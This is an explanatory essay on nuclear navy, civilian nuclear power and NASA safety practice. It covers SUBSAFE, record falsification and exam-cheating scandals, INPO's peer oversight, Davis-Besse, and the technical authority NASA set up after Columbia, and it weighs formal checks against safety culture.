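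The second lapse was more worrying because the rules already existed. In 1984 the Naval Sea Systems Command ordered a review of the whole program, and in 1985 it set up an independent SUBSAFE office. Its audits found discrepancies inside the boundary, and several certified components broke down. Senior engineers then visited submarine facilities, and the *Challenger* accident in January 1986 added urgency. The engineers found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who had begun to treat standards as goals. The court had found the same attitude at Portsmouth 23 years earlier.

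The independent compliance office did not exist for the first 22 years, so the three-way separation in its present form can't explain the clean safety record of that period.

The Navy guards against forgetting mainly through yearly training. Staff at the submarine headquarters must watch a video about *Thresher* and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the instructor reminds them that people were dying as it was made. They also study *Challenger* and a fatal fire on the submarine USS *Bonefish* in 1988. Each April, bases and shipyards hold memorial services where someone reads out the names of *Thresher*'s dead. Eccles lists the dangers as ignorance, arrogance and complacency. The training seems to address all three by teaching new engineers why a missing signature matters and reminding experienced ones that capable people got it wrong.

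No published study has measured whether the training changes what people do. It probably helps people take a tedious form seriously, which matters in a program that depends on thousands of people filling in forms correctly. But people who have grown complacent are unlikely to notice it in themselves, and in the 1980s audits and failing parts exposed the complacency. The training also can't replace experienced staff. By 1998 the command was losing about 750 engineers a year. It later hired more than 1,000, but Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that he was still worried about its ability to oversee submarine construction and maintenance properly.

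## Cheating and falsified records in the nuclear navy and its suppliers

SUBSAFE and NR's inspections both depend on people recording their work honestly. Since 2007 the Navy and the Justice Department have disclosed several cases of cheating and falsified records. Sailors skipped tests of reactor water, instructors studied stolen answers, and a foundry's laboratory director changed failing results to passing ones. Most of these people had worked for years in organizations that regularly stressed integrity.

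### Required work that people skipped

A naval reactor needs extremely pure cooling water because water with the wrong chemistry can erode the parts it touches, so crews test it on a fixed schedule. In October 2007, HeraldNet's *Sailors skipped nuclear sub safety checks* reported that sailors on the attack submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped a required daily analysis for more than a month and falsified the records to hide it. Other members of the submarine's squadron noticed the lapse during a routine examination.

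According to the Navy's final report, as summarized by Fox News, crew members had been falsifying weekly chemical tests as far back as November 2006. The Navy disciplined 11 officers and sailors for this and for cheating on officer advancement exams, and it dismissed the captain and the chief engineer. The submarine had just spent seven months in the Pacific, and inspectors found no damage to the reactor core.

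A sailor can easily fall into the habit of copying down yesterday's number because water that was fine yesterday is usually fine today, and the copied number is usually right. But the test is meant to catch the day when the water is not fine, and a copied number would hide the problem. False entries could also mislead the yearly examining board, which reads the same records.

In 2024 a similar problem came out at Newport News Shipbuilding, the HII-owned yard in Virginia that builds the Navy's aircraft carriers and many of its submarines. Fabey's *HII acknowledges welding shortcuts on carriers and submarines as lawmakers investigate* quotes the yard's spokesman as saying that some welders had "knowingly circumvented certain welding procedures", though the company saw no sign of malicious intent. Janes reported that an executive later told investors that fewer than two dozen welders had not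 consistently followed procedure.

Even so few welders can affect many ships. Ziezulewicz (2024), in *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work*, reported that the Navy was reviewing at least 23 ships. Three were already in service: the carrier *George Washington* and the submarines *New Jersey* and *Hyman G. Rickover*. The Navy said the bad welds were not on parts that would affect the ships' safety or operation. According to WTKR, a Virginia television station, the yard's president said publicly that shipbuilders had exposed the problem by reporting themselves or calling the company's hotline. The company notified the Justice Department, but no public charges or settlement seem to have followed. In its early statements, the company did not say when the shortcuts began.

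The Navy had dealt with bad welding before. In March 1981, Vice Admiral Earl Fowler told a Senate subcommittee that faulty welds and inferior steel had significantly delayed submarines at General Dynamics' yard, and he called the workmanship "shocking" (Congressional Research Service, 1985). Days later, Navy secretary John Lehman, citing delays to the 21 submarines under construction there, withdrew three of four new contracts from competition and gave them to Newport News.

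In August 2025 the Navy ordered a stand-down and an audit after its medical bureau said the service had improperly conducted radiation medical examinations, which check the health of people who work around radiation. *Navy orders stand down, audit after improper radiation exams* (Ceder, 2025) describes errors in how the Navy did the examinations rather than cheating, so this most recent case may not involve dishonesty.

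### Passing an exam without the knowledge

Christopher Brownfield, a former submarine officer, described cheating on nuclear qualification exams aboard USS *Hartford* in a 2010 book and in an article that the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Culture Problem Surfaces From the Deep* (2010) quotes at length. After he failed his first exam, colleagues asked why he had not used the "study guide". The guide he then received was the answer key to his next exam. He handed it back and failed again. He passed on the fifth attempt, but writes that senior members of the crew falsified some of his scores to avoid attention from headquarters. Another officer told him that nobody else had passed honestly.

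Brownfield later taught at the Navy's submarine school, where he heard similar stories from members of roughly a dozen other crews. He concluded that most of the fleet did something of the kind. His account of the rest of the fleet is much weaker evidence than his first-hand account of the *Hartford* because it rests on conversations with colleagues.

Admiral Kirkland Donald, then NR's director, took the general problem seriously. In September 2010 he emailed the Navy's top officer about Brownfield's claims and admitted that "we still have occasional events" showing that the Navy had not solved it. The Associated Press obtained the email, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Navy exam-cheating may fall into 'grey area'* describes it.

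Two months later the Navy found a cheating ring on USS *Memphis*. Sailors had received answers by email, taken tests without a proctor and openly asked officers for answer keys. The Navy investigated 10 crew members at first, according to The Day's *USS Memphis commanding officer relieved of duty* (2010), and about 10 percent of the crew were eventually removed. The Navy also removed the captain. He had not taken part, but the Navy said he had "fostered an environment" that failed to uphold its standards of integrity. Neither account explains how the Navy found the ring or how long it had lasted.

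One of the *Memphis* sailors complained that the punishment was unfair because so many others did the same. An inspector general investigated, and in December 2011 the commander of the Atlantic submarine force called the claims unsubstantiated. Brownfield said that investigators never contacted him, which, if so, makes the finding less convincing.

Old Salt Blog's *Cheating Scandal on Submarine USS Memphis* reprints part of an Associated Press story in which several former officers blamed the exams. They said commanders competing to look proficient had made the tests so hard, and so far removed from the job, that sailors bent the rules to pass. If so, the ships had departed from NR's practice of setting only achievable requirements. An unrealistic exam does harm even when the sailors who cheat on it are competent, because they get practice in signing false statements.

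That explanation fits the largest known case less well. NR trains students on reactors aboard two converted submarines moored in Charleston, South Carolina. Instructors on one of them had to pass a written exam to qualify as *engineering watch supervisor*, one of 11 positions on the team that runs the reactor. They had already qualified as students and again at sea, so they should have been able to pass it. Admiral John Richardson, by then NR's director, also said that promotion in his program did not depend on near-perfect scores, according to the Department of Defense (2014) transcript of his briefing.

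Burns (2014) reports in *Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* that sometime before 2007 somebody took the master file of tests and answers from a Navy computer. Sailors called it the "Pencil Files" and shared copies by personal email, compact disk and thumb drive. The file contained all 600 answers to five versions of the test, and candidates used a "Pencil Number" to identify which version to expect. The cheating went on for at least seven years because the five versions came up in a predictable order and the questions had barely changed since 2004. The Navy's written rules required frequent changes, but nobody had enforced them.

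Investigators implicated 78 senior enlisted sailors. Richardson cleared 32 and removed 34 from the program, and the Navy began discharging those 34. Two others had their punishment suspended. The other 10, whom he considered the ringleaders, were still under criminal investigation that August. Many of the accused had told Richardson that they saw little risk of getting caught. NR tightened its control of the exams, and Richardson said he would also relieve some of the pressure on instructors and strengthen their ethics training.

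Their superiors fared much better. Richardson wrote, as Courthouse News reported, that the Navy would hold responsible officials to account for letting the cheating go undetected for seven years, but in the end he gave one officer a verbal warning. An NR spokesman told Bradley (2014), in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation*, that the executive officer who coordinated the tests had held the job for only a small part of that time. This is fair to him, but it is also the situation Rickover warned about. The captain of the *Memphis* lost his command over a cheating ring he had not joined, while Richardson publicly took full responsibility for Charleston with no visible consequences.

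### Forged steel tests at the Bradken foundry

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made steel castings that shipyards used in submarine hulls. The Navy required tests of each batch to show that the steel was strong and tough enough to survive events such as a collision. From 1985 to 2017 the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified results for at least 240 batches, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy, according to Fox News' *Metallurgist Elaine Thomas pleads guilty to fraud after falsifying steel-test results*. She recorded many castings as passing laboratory tests that they had failed, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022).

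The fraud lasted 32 years and continued after Bradken bought the foundry in 2008. It ended in 2017 after another laboratory employee noticed altered test cards. Bradken told the Navy about the discrepancies but at first suggested they were not fraud. In June 2020 the Department of Justice announced that the company had paid $10.9 million and entered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a criminal case while the company meets certain conditions. Thomas received two and a half years in prison and a $50,000 fine, KNKX reported. Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed, though the Navy had to do extra work to make sure the submarines were safe.

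Thomas told investigators she had passed some failing steel because she thought it was stupid to require tests at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. She may have sincerely believed the steel was good enough. Under NR's rules or SUBSAFE's, an engineer with that opinion can ask the technical authority to change the requirement. Thomas instead waived it alone and in secret, so nobody who knew more about submarines could tell her why it existed.

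The case also shows a limit of objective quality evidence, the records that SUBSAFE accepts in place of anyone's assurance. If the same person runs a test and records the result, and nobody repeats the test, the record still depends on that person's word. A small amount of independent testing would probably have exposed the falsification. Results were falsified for half the batches, so retesting five at random would have had about a 97 percent chance of including at least one falsified result.

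### How the cases came to light

| Case | How long it lasted | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| USS *Hampton* | Less than a year | The squadron, in a routine examination |
| USS *Memphis* | Not public | Not public |
| Charleston | At least seven years | An instructor whom others had invited to cheat |
| Bradken | 32 years | A laboratory employee |
| Newport News | Not public | Welders and their coworkers |

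Colleagues exposed three of the five cases, including the two longest. Inspections can still be useful, because a false entry that an inspector catches in its first week never makes the news. But several inspections missed the cheating at Charleston. NR's field staff had watched these instructors at work and raised no major concerns. At Richardson's request, the Navy's inspector general had also spent about four months reviewing how the nuclear program trains and examines people, but that review did not produce the report of cheating.

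The field staff may have missed the cheating because the instructors could run the reactor. An instructor who cheated on the written exam still had to pass a three-person oral board and a practical evaluation, and Richardson said those checks appeared valid. If the instructors were competent, inspectors watching them would have seen nothing wrong. The other checks therefore protected the reactor fairly well when the written exam failed, but they could not reveal the cheating.

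The sailor who reported the Charleston cheating ring had mixed motives. The day after learning of the cheating, Richardson credited the Navy's constant emphasis on integrity for the report. His investigators later concluded that news reports about cheating by Air Force missile officers in Montana had raised the sailor's fear of being caught enough "to outweigh the group behavior of his peers". The sailor had hesitated at first because he thought the cheating was so widespread. Seven others who knew about it said they kept quiet for fear of repercussions. The Navy's culture did not lead anyone to report the ring for seven years, and the sailor finally did so partly because the Air Force had caught its own cheaters.

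The known cases suggest that others probably remain hidden, though nobody can say how many. The Navy's early estimates, such as a month of skipped tests on the *Hampton* and 20 to 30 cheaters at Charleston, tended to be too low. Long-running schemes also leave few public traces. If one ring started every ten years and lasted seven, people would be cheating in seven years out of ten, but the Navy would announce only one scandal a decade. When the Navy punished the *Memphis* crew in 2010, the Charleston instructors had already been sharing answers for at least three years.

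In 2014 The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon cheating scandals* reported that the Pentagon treated the cheating as an ethical failure, while critics blamed an outdated testing system. The Charleston case supports both views. The instructors knew they were breaking the rules, but a predictable exam that hardly changed for ten years made cheating easy and nearly safe. Changing the questions regularly would have made the stolen file useless even if no one's ethics improved.

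### Rickover's gifts

Rickover's own conduct tests whether strong personal conviction makes controls unnecessary. In 1985 five congressional committees, the Justice Department and other agencies were investigating claims that General Dynamics had overcharged the government by hundreds of millions of dollars. During the investigations, it emerged that the company had been giving Rickover presents. Time's *Overrun Silent, Overrun Deep* says that if he liked a tie clasp a company employee was wearing, even a gold one, he reached over and traded his cheap one for it.

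Lehman, still the Navy secretary, at first called the gifts "little trinkets". He later put a letter of censure in Rickover's file, and the Navy published a 32-page report that valued the gifts at $68,703. Time's *Fresh Fish for Rickover* lists earrings and a pendant worth $1,125, as well as $1,871 for cleaning Rickover's suits, and says he had demanded some of the gifts. The censure had little practical effect because Rickover had already retired.

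In Rickover's defense, the gifts were spread over about two decades, or roughly $3,400 a year, and Lehman, who had forced him out, had reason to make the total look large. Rickover said that his conscience was clear and that no favor had ever affected a decision. He may well have been right, since he had spent years publicly fighting General Dynamics and other shipbuilders over their claims for extra payment.

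Nobody could check what Rickover said about his own motives, which is why governments forbid gifts from contractors. NR's procedures gave him the independent check he had recommended in 1979, but only on technical questions. NR had no such check on his dealings with contractors, because everyone there who might have objected reported to him.

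## Attempts to copy the naval model in civilian nuclear power and at NASA

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread the situation, cut back the emergency cooling, and took more than two hours to stop the leak. About half of the reactor core melted, although little radiation escaped. The Navy had been running reactors since 1953 without such an accident, and Congress wanted to know what power companies could learn from the Navy.

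### Rickover on naval and commercial reactors

Rickover knew both naval and civilian plants, because he was also responsible for the power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. When a House subcommittee questioned him that May, he declined to judge the accident, saying that not all the facts were in and that a government employee should not make pronouncements about a matter that might end up in court.

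He did explain how the plants differed. A naval reactor has to withstand far greater shocks than the earthquakes that civilian designers plan for, and it has to change power much faster. A ship at sea also has no electrical grid to supply power if its reactor stops. NR therefore built wide safety margins into almost every part of the plant. The reactor at Three Mile Island had much less margin, because its steam generators held little water and could boil dry within minutes.

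Staffing also differed. About a quarter of Rickover's headquarters engineers had been in the program for more than 20 years. Sailors who used illegal drugs after joining the Navy lost their reactor jobs permanently, even if they performed well afterward. Few power companies had that much control over their staff.

Rickover had warned against copying parts of his system separately, but the industry had little choice, because dozens of competing companies could not become one office under one director.

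### How INPO works

A presidential commission led by John Kemeny reported on the Three Mile Island accident in October 1979 and called on the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit inspection body. They chose Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral and the first captain of *Nautilus*, as its first president, and many of his early staff had also served in the nuclear navy. Naval veterans are still prominent at INPO. Bob Willard, its president in early 2026, is a retired admiral, and Jeff Place, an executive vice president, started out as an enlisted machinist's mate on nuclear submarines.

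One of INPO's main jobs is to collect reports of problems at nuclear plants, look for patterns and send recommendations to every plant. Before the Three Mile Island accident, no clear warning reached its operators about a similar event at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. In September 1977, 18 months before the accident, the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at Davis-Besse. The Davis-Besse operators worked out what was wrong in about 20 minutes, and the plant was running at low power, so it suffered no serious harm. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos warning that operators might repeat the mistake made at Davis-Besse, but the warning was not clearly passed on to Three Mile Island.

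INPO has about 300 staff, plus 60 people on loan from the industry, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Its teams review plants on site with experienced people from other companies. When they find a significant gap, they write up an "area for improvement" with its causes and follow the plant's efforts to close it. INPO also collects performance data between visits and sorts plants into four levels of attention. Just under 70 percent of plants were at the lowest level in January 2026, and INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030.

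These methods resemble those of NR's field offices and visiting inspectors, but INPO has less power over the companies it inspects. Its board consists of utility chief executives, and it cannot order a reactor to shut down. It influences companies largely through embarrassment and money. The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO gives each plant a confidential rating and shows chief executives at a private meeting how their plants compare. An executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who understand the rating and have their own reason to press him, because an accident at his plant could turn the public against theirs. Ratings also affect what a company pays Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together.

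Confidentiality probably makes this easier, because a plant manager can show a visiting team his problems without the newspapers reporting them. But it also prevents residents near a plant from learning how INPO rates it, and outsiders cannot check whether INPO is too lenient with its own members.

Peer pressure was not enough at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose management INPO criticized for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's directors. The NRC's order gave the letter much of its force, and the utility's two top executives left in 1988.

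The law also supports INPO more directly in the training of plant staff. NRC rules require proper training programs, and the commission lets an accrediting board run by INPO decide whether utilities have them. Five members judge each case, three of them from outside the utilities, and each program comes up for renewal every six years. Place told Gallier that this is INPO's only activity tied directly to NRC regulation.

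### Evidence on plant performance

American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent in 2002. Over the same years, they had far fewer unplanned shutdowns, and none had another accident like the one at Three Mile Island. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but its share is hard to determine because every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member, so researchers have no nonmembers for comparison.

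According to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), researchers at MIT modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and concluded that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. Such a model has to assume what would have happened without INPO, and a lot else changed during those years, including the NRC's rules, which were tightened after the accident. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, credits later improvement jointly to company culture, the NRC, INPO and rules that concentrate on the largest risks.

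The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram reported in 2012 that plants raised their output by about 10 percent after states opened their electricity markets and a few large companies bought up reactors. Reliable output is only indirect evidence of safety. Unplanned shutdowns strain equipment and often begin with a fault, so having fewer of them is a good sign, but a company can also raise output by putting off an inspection.

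In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) compared survey answers from about 2,900 workers at 63 American nuclear sites with the sites' performance records. Sites where workers described a stronger safety culture tended to do better on several measures.

This is better evidence than the usual stories about famous accidents, since it covers nearly the whole industry, but it has three limits:

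- With 63 sites, a correlation of about 0.25 is enough to count as statistically significant, and one that size accounts for only about 6 percent of the differences between sites.
- People at a plant that runs smoothly may describe its culture favorably because it runs smoothly, so the influence could go either way.
- Every site in the study had INPO reviews, NRC inspectors and detailed procedures, so the results cannot tell anyone how a good culture would do without them.

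Two of the study's three authors worked for the NRC and one for INPO. They had good access to the data, but their employers had long promoted safety culture.

### Davis-Besse in 2002

Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had failed in 1977, came close to a much worse accident in 2002. That March, workers repairing the reactor's steel lid found a cavity about the size of a football. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reaction, had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling.

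The leak had probably gone on for several years, and it had left signs. Rust particles clogged air monitor filters so quickly that workers had to replace them every couple of days. Inspectors found dried boric acid on the lid in 2000, but the company restarted the plant without cleaning it all off or looking at the metal underneath. FirstEnergy, the owner, later concluded that its managers had put production first and done the minimum that regulations required.

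INPO's review teams and the NRC's permanent on-site inspectors also missed the corrosion during these years. In 2001, after cracks turned up at a similar plant, the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect their lids by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refueling, in the spring. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The commission's inspector general found that the staff agreed largely to spare the company the cost.

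FirstEnergy's plant stayed closed for two years, and INPO responded by writing principles of a strong safety culture for the industry. In 2006 FirstEnergy paid $28 million to settle a criminal case after admitting that employees had misled the NRC about earlier inspections.

The failure is evidence against relying on INPO alone, but it does not support relying on a regulator alone, since the NRC had the authority to act and gave way. NR was less exposed to this pressure because it designs and runs its reactors for one customer and loses no revenue when a ship stays in port. However, competition for profit does not necessarily make plants less safe. The economist Catherine Hausman compared plants that states had opened to market competition with those they had not, and in 2014 reported no sign that safety had worsened.

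### The start-ups of 2026

INPO was founded on the idea that one company's accident could ruin all the others. Several new reactor companies now seem less convinced that they need INPO. The Department of Energy chose nine companies for a pilot program that aimed to have new reactors running by July 4, 2026. In April, Camacho found that only one of them, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join that year, and three others said they might join an INPO program later. Most of the rest gave no clear answer.

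Some of the reluctance is reasonable. INPO developed its methods around very large plants, and a small reactor contains much less radioactive material. An adviser to one company, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Investors also want to protect the companies' designs from competitors, and INPO has been negotiating confidentiality agreements with several companies. By April, its supplier program had 11 reactor vendors, including some newcomers.

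But the government is also loosening its oversight. The NRC planned to reduce plant inspections, and its chair, Ho Nieh, justified this partly by the industry's strong safety culture. He called INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That argument works for the existing plants, which all belong to INPO, but not for a company that has never run a reactor and has not joined.

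The pilot companies also get their authorization from the Department of Energy, so the NRC's training rule, the only firm legal link between INPO and the government, may not apply to them until they seek a commercial license. Insurers could still bring some of them into INPO, because insurers use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

### Columbia and the right to stop an operation

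NASA tried to borrow from the Navy after losing a second shuttle crew. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned to Earth on February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA officials told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that their philosophy allowed any employee to halt an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that this "did not reflect reality", and the events of *Columbia*'s flight support that conclusion.

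A team of engineers wanted pictures of the wing from orbit, but Shuttle managers refused the request. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris used to test the computer model they relied on, and they mentioned this on the last line of a crowded slide. Their 40-minute briefing was reduced to a three-minute item at the managers' meeting, where the chair was already looking for confirmation that the foam posed no danger. The safety staff in these meetings said almost nothing.

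The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that Shuttle safety worked well on the shop floor, so a technician there may have been able to stop a job. The right to stop work failed when the decision was expensive and the evidence unclear. For example, the engineers who were worried about the foam did not have the authority to get a photograph of the possible damage.

Two structural problems made objections less likely. Shuttle managers paid the space centers for their safety staff, so the program's budget affected how much checking it got. One official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held four safety roles at once, and in one of them he reviewed his own work for headquarters.

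After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office but left the safety staff under the space centers, and the programs they checked still funded them. In the decade before the *Columbia* accident, the Shuttle's budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power, and NASA handed much of its own inspection work to a contractor. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that by 2003 the "silent safety program" of 1986 had returned.

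### The models the board compared

The board looked at NR, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, which it thought managed similar risks better. The Aerospace Corporation is a nonprofit with about 3,200 employees that checks rockets for the Air Force. Its engineers, who have no schedule to keep, follow a rocket from the first design requirements to launch, do their own analysis and testing, and then tell the Air Force in writing whether they have verified that the rocket is ready.

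According to the board, the rockets that the corporation reviewed failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The comparison is rough because commercial launches may have included more new rockets, which fail more often, and the board did not list the number of launches behind each figure. The reviewers also missed a misplaced decimal point in the software of an Air Force Titan rocket, and in April 1999 the error left a satellite in a useless orbit.

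The board concluded that none of the three organizations let managers with deadlines control technical requirements. This is true of SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, but at NR it is true only below the director, who is responsible for both the projects and the requirements. The board was therefore recommending SUBSAFE's separation of powers more than NR's system.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board told NASA to set up an independent technical authority that would own the Shuttle's technical standards and be the only body able to waive them. The authority would also verify that each launch was ready, and headquarters would fund it directly. Perhaps most usefully, it would decide which events counted as anomalies. Shuttle managers had seen foam hit the orbiter for 22 years and had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. NASA's main problem database recorded a strike only if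 somebody had declared it an anomaly, so the pattern looked smaller than it was.

The board did not require NASA to set up the new authority before flying again, only to produce a detailed plan for reorganizing. According to the summary in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), most of the organizational changes were for the middle and long term, while the conditions for the next launch mainly concerned foam, cameras and repairs. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, was already worried that the agency was rushing toward unrealistic launch dates.

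### NASA's technical authority after 2003

In April 2005, Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) listed an independently funded authority, meant to supply an engineering "conscience", among the changes that NASA officials said they had made. The authority was a network of named experts, rather than an office, who held warrants from the chief engineer. Some warrants covered a system such as the orbiter, and others covered a discipline across the agency. Within their subjects, the experts set the requirements and approved any departure from them. They could not report to a program manager, and a headquarters fund paid for their work. On questions of human safety, their authority was equal to the program manager's, and headquarters settled disputes. This was fairly close to SUBSAFE's system of warrants.

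The arrangement lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at the space centers in 2006. The departments controlled the requirements in their disciplines and shared authority with a chief engineer on each project. The safety offices had similar authority over safety requirements. NASA kept some senior experts as "technical fellows" who could advise but had no technical authority.

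Griffin still wanted separate lines of command, which met only in the administrator's office. In *The Role of Governance* (Griffin, 2013), an essay written around 2007, he argued that program managers will always want to finish on time and engineers will always want to do things perfectly, so either the project or the agency suffers if one side controls the other. Before a flight, the engineers had to certify that the requirements were adequate, the program manager had to certify that the shuttle met them, and the safety staff had to certify that the manager had complied.

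This version has one advantage over the warrants. The engineers who do the work are also responsible for the rules, as they are at NR, so they can't leave safety to a distant expert. But the board had wanted an authority with its own funding and no stake in the schedule, and a center's engineering department depends on the programs for much of its work.

Griffin cited the shuttle flight STS-121 as an example of the system working. Program managers decided to launch, and the engineering and safety side appealed because more foam could come off the tank. The dispute went up to Griffin, who approved the launch, and *Discovery* flew safely in July 2006. The objection reached the top, which had not happened with *Columbia*. But Griffin was also responsible for keeping the Shuttle program going, with a space station to finish and a plan to retire the fleet in 2010. The safe landing doesn't prove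 he was right, since *Columbia*'s managers had also seen many shuttles survive foam strikes.

Attitudes at NASA changed more slowly than its organization chart. An outside group spent two years checking NASA's response to the accident, and seven of its 26 members, including Rickover's former deputy at NR, William Wegner, added their own criticisms to its final report. The seven describe a review in February 2005 at which a senior manager said, "Items don't have to be certified to fly," and nobody at the table objected (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*).

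They also found that engineers had built hardware before anyone wrote its requirements, because managers kept expecting to launch within months. The fleet stayed on the ground for two and a half years, so the haste gained little. Critics had complained that the Shuttle had too many waivers, so the fuel tank project put its unfinished certification work in a "Verification Limitations Document" to avoid needing any. This kept the number of waivers down but brought the tank no closer to meeting its requirements.

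These were the seven members' personal observations, not findings of the whole group, and the seven agreed that many improvements to the Shuttle were real. Griffin had asked for their comments to go into the report, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*. NASA flew the Shuttle until 2011 without losing another crew, and its project rules still provide for technical authorities in engineering, safety and health.

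### What carried over

A commentator in SpaceNews argued that NASA should not have tried to copy the Navy at all, because the agency exists to do research and build new things and could not reorganize around the discipline of nuclear submarines without losing what made it good. NASA does often have to fly something that nobody has flown before, but this is a better argument against adopting NR's detailed rules than against letting someone other than the program manager decide when to waive a rule.

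Rickover's warning that the parts of his system work only together proved too strong. INPO borrowed the inspections by experienced operators, the training standards and the study of small faults, without the single director, and the plants very likely became safer. Companies and agencies could adopt these practices fairly easily because the people in charge kept their authority over decisions. The industry and NASA had more trouble copying the power to refuse. INPO never had it, the NRC had it but hesitated to use it at Davis-Besse, and NASA gave it to independent experts for about a year before moving it back into the centers.

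Culture was even harder to copy. In *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, written for the NRC, Branch and Olson (2011) found no simple, reliable way to improve a weak safety culture, and plenty of evidence that deliberate attempts to change how people in an established organization think often fail. Rickover had avoided much of this difficulty by hiring people straight out of college, while INPO and NASA had to start with organizations whose people already had their own way of doing things.

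## Has any successful safety culture done without formal checks?

Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE, INPO and NASA all combined conviction with formal checks, so their records cannot be used to judge what conviction achieves alone. A counterexample would be an organization that does work in which one mistake can kill many people, has kept a good record for so long that luck is an unlikely explanation, and has no written requirements, qualification examinations or independent inspection. No organization that researchers have studied closely meets this test. A few come close in part of their work, and those cases help to distinguish what culture does well from what it does badly.

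### Whether shared culture can replace rules

Perrow doubted that one organization can combine local improvisation with strict central control, and his doubt applies directly to reactors. An operator facing strange readings needs room to interpret them. But if he acts on a theory he hasn't shared, a colleague in another compartment may unknowingly work against him.

In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), the psychologist Karl Weick argued that people who share assumptions about what matters and what to do can act alone and still predict what the others will do. Two air traffic controllers who have never met can hand off an aircraft because both learned the same way of thinking about it. Weick saw culture and standard procedures as two ways of producing order, and thought that only culture left room for improvisation.

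This is the best theoretical reason to expect a counterexample, but Weick added that an organization must centralize before it can decentralize, so that everyone works from the same premises. It usually does this by training people, and it needs some way to find out whether the training worked.

Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender, both former nuclear submariners, took up that point in a 1995 article on American nuclear submarines. They agreed with Weick that culture could make a dangerous system reliable, but argued that culture and formal structure supported each other. To qualify in submarines, for example, a new sailor has to learn every major system on the boat, including those he'll never operate, and pass an oral examination by experienced shipmates before he can wear the submariners' badge. The examination is a formal control that also produces the shared knowledge on which Weick's kind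 of delegation depends.

The Berkeley researchers listed what high-reliability organizations had in common. *High reliability organizations* (2019) gives a typical list: leaders who put safety first, backup channels for decisions, authority close to the problem, a strong culture, and continuous operation and training. Most of these are compatible with heavy formal control, but some writers in this school treated bureaucratic rules mainly as an obstacle to expert judgment.

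Scott Sagan, in *The limits of safety* (1993), applied the lists to American nuclear weapons and concluded that backup systems, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the weapons safe. In one of his cases, on October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead rang the bell for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

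The Air Force had both devoted crews and many formal controls, so Sagan's evidence does not favor either. It does support Perrow's warning about extra safety devices. Sagan also found that organizations covered up some of their mistakes, and a proud, loyal group may be especially tempted to do that.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticized both schools. Perrow had sorted whole industries by complexity and coupling, but this predicted accidents poorly. He put nuclear weapons in the most dangerous group, though none had ever detonated by accident, and manufacturing in the safest, though refineries and chemical plants have frequent accidents.

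Leveson and colleagues objected that the Berkeley school had chosen its organizations because they succeeded. If ten companies with excellent records all hold a safety meeting every morning, nobody can credit the meetings until someone checks whether companies with terrible records hold them too. The chosen organizations were also unusual in that they understood their slowly changing technology almost completely and safety rarely conflicted with their purpose. Air traffic control, for example, exists to keep aircraft apart. NASA, by contrast, had a space station to finish, and before the *Columbia* accident it gave Shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline.

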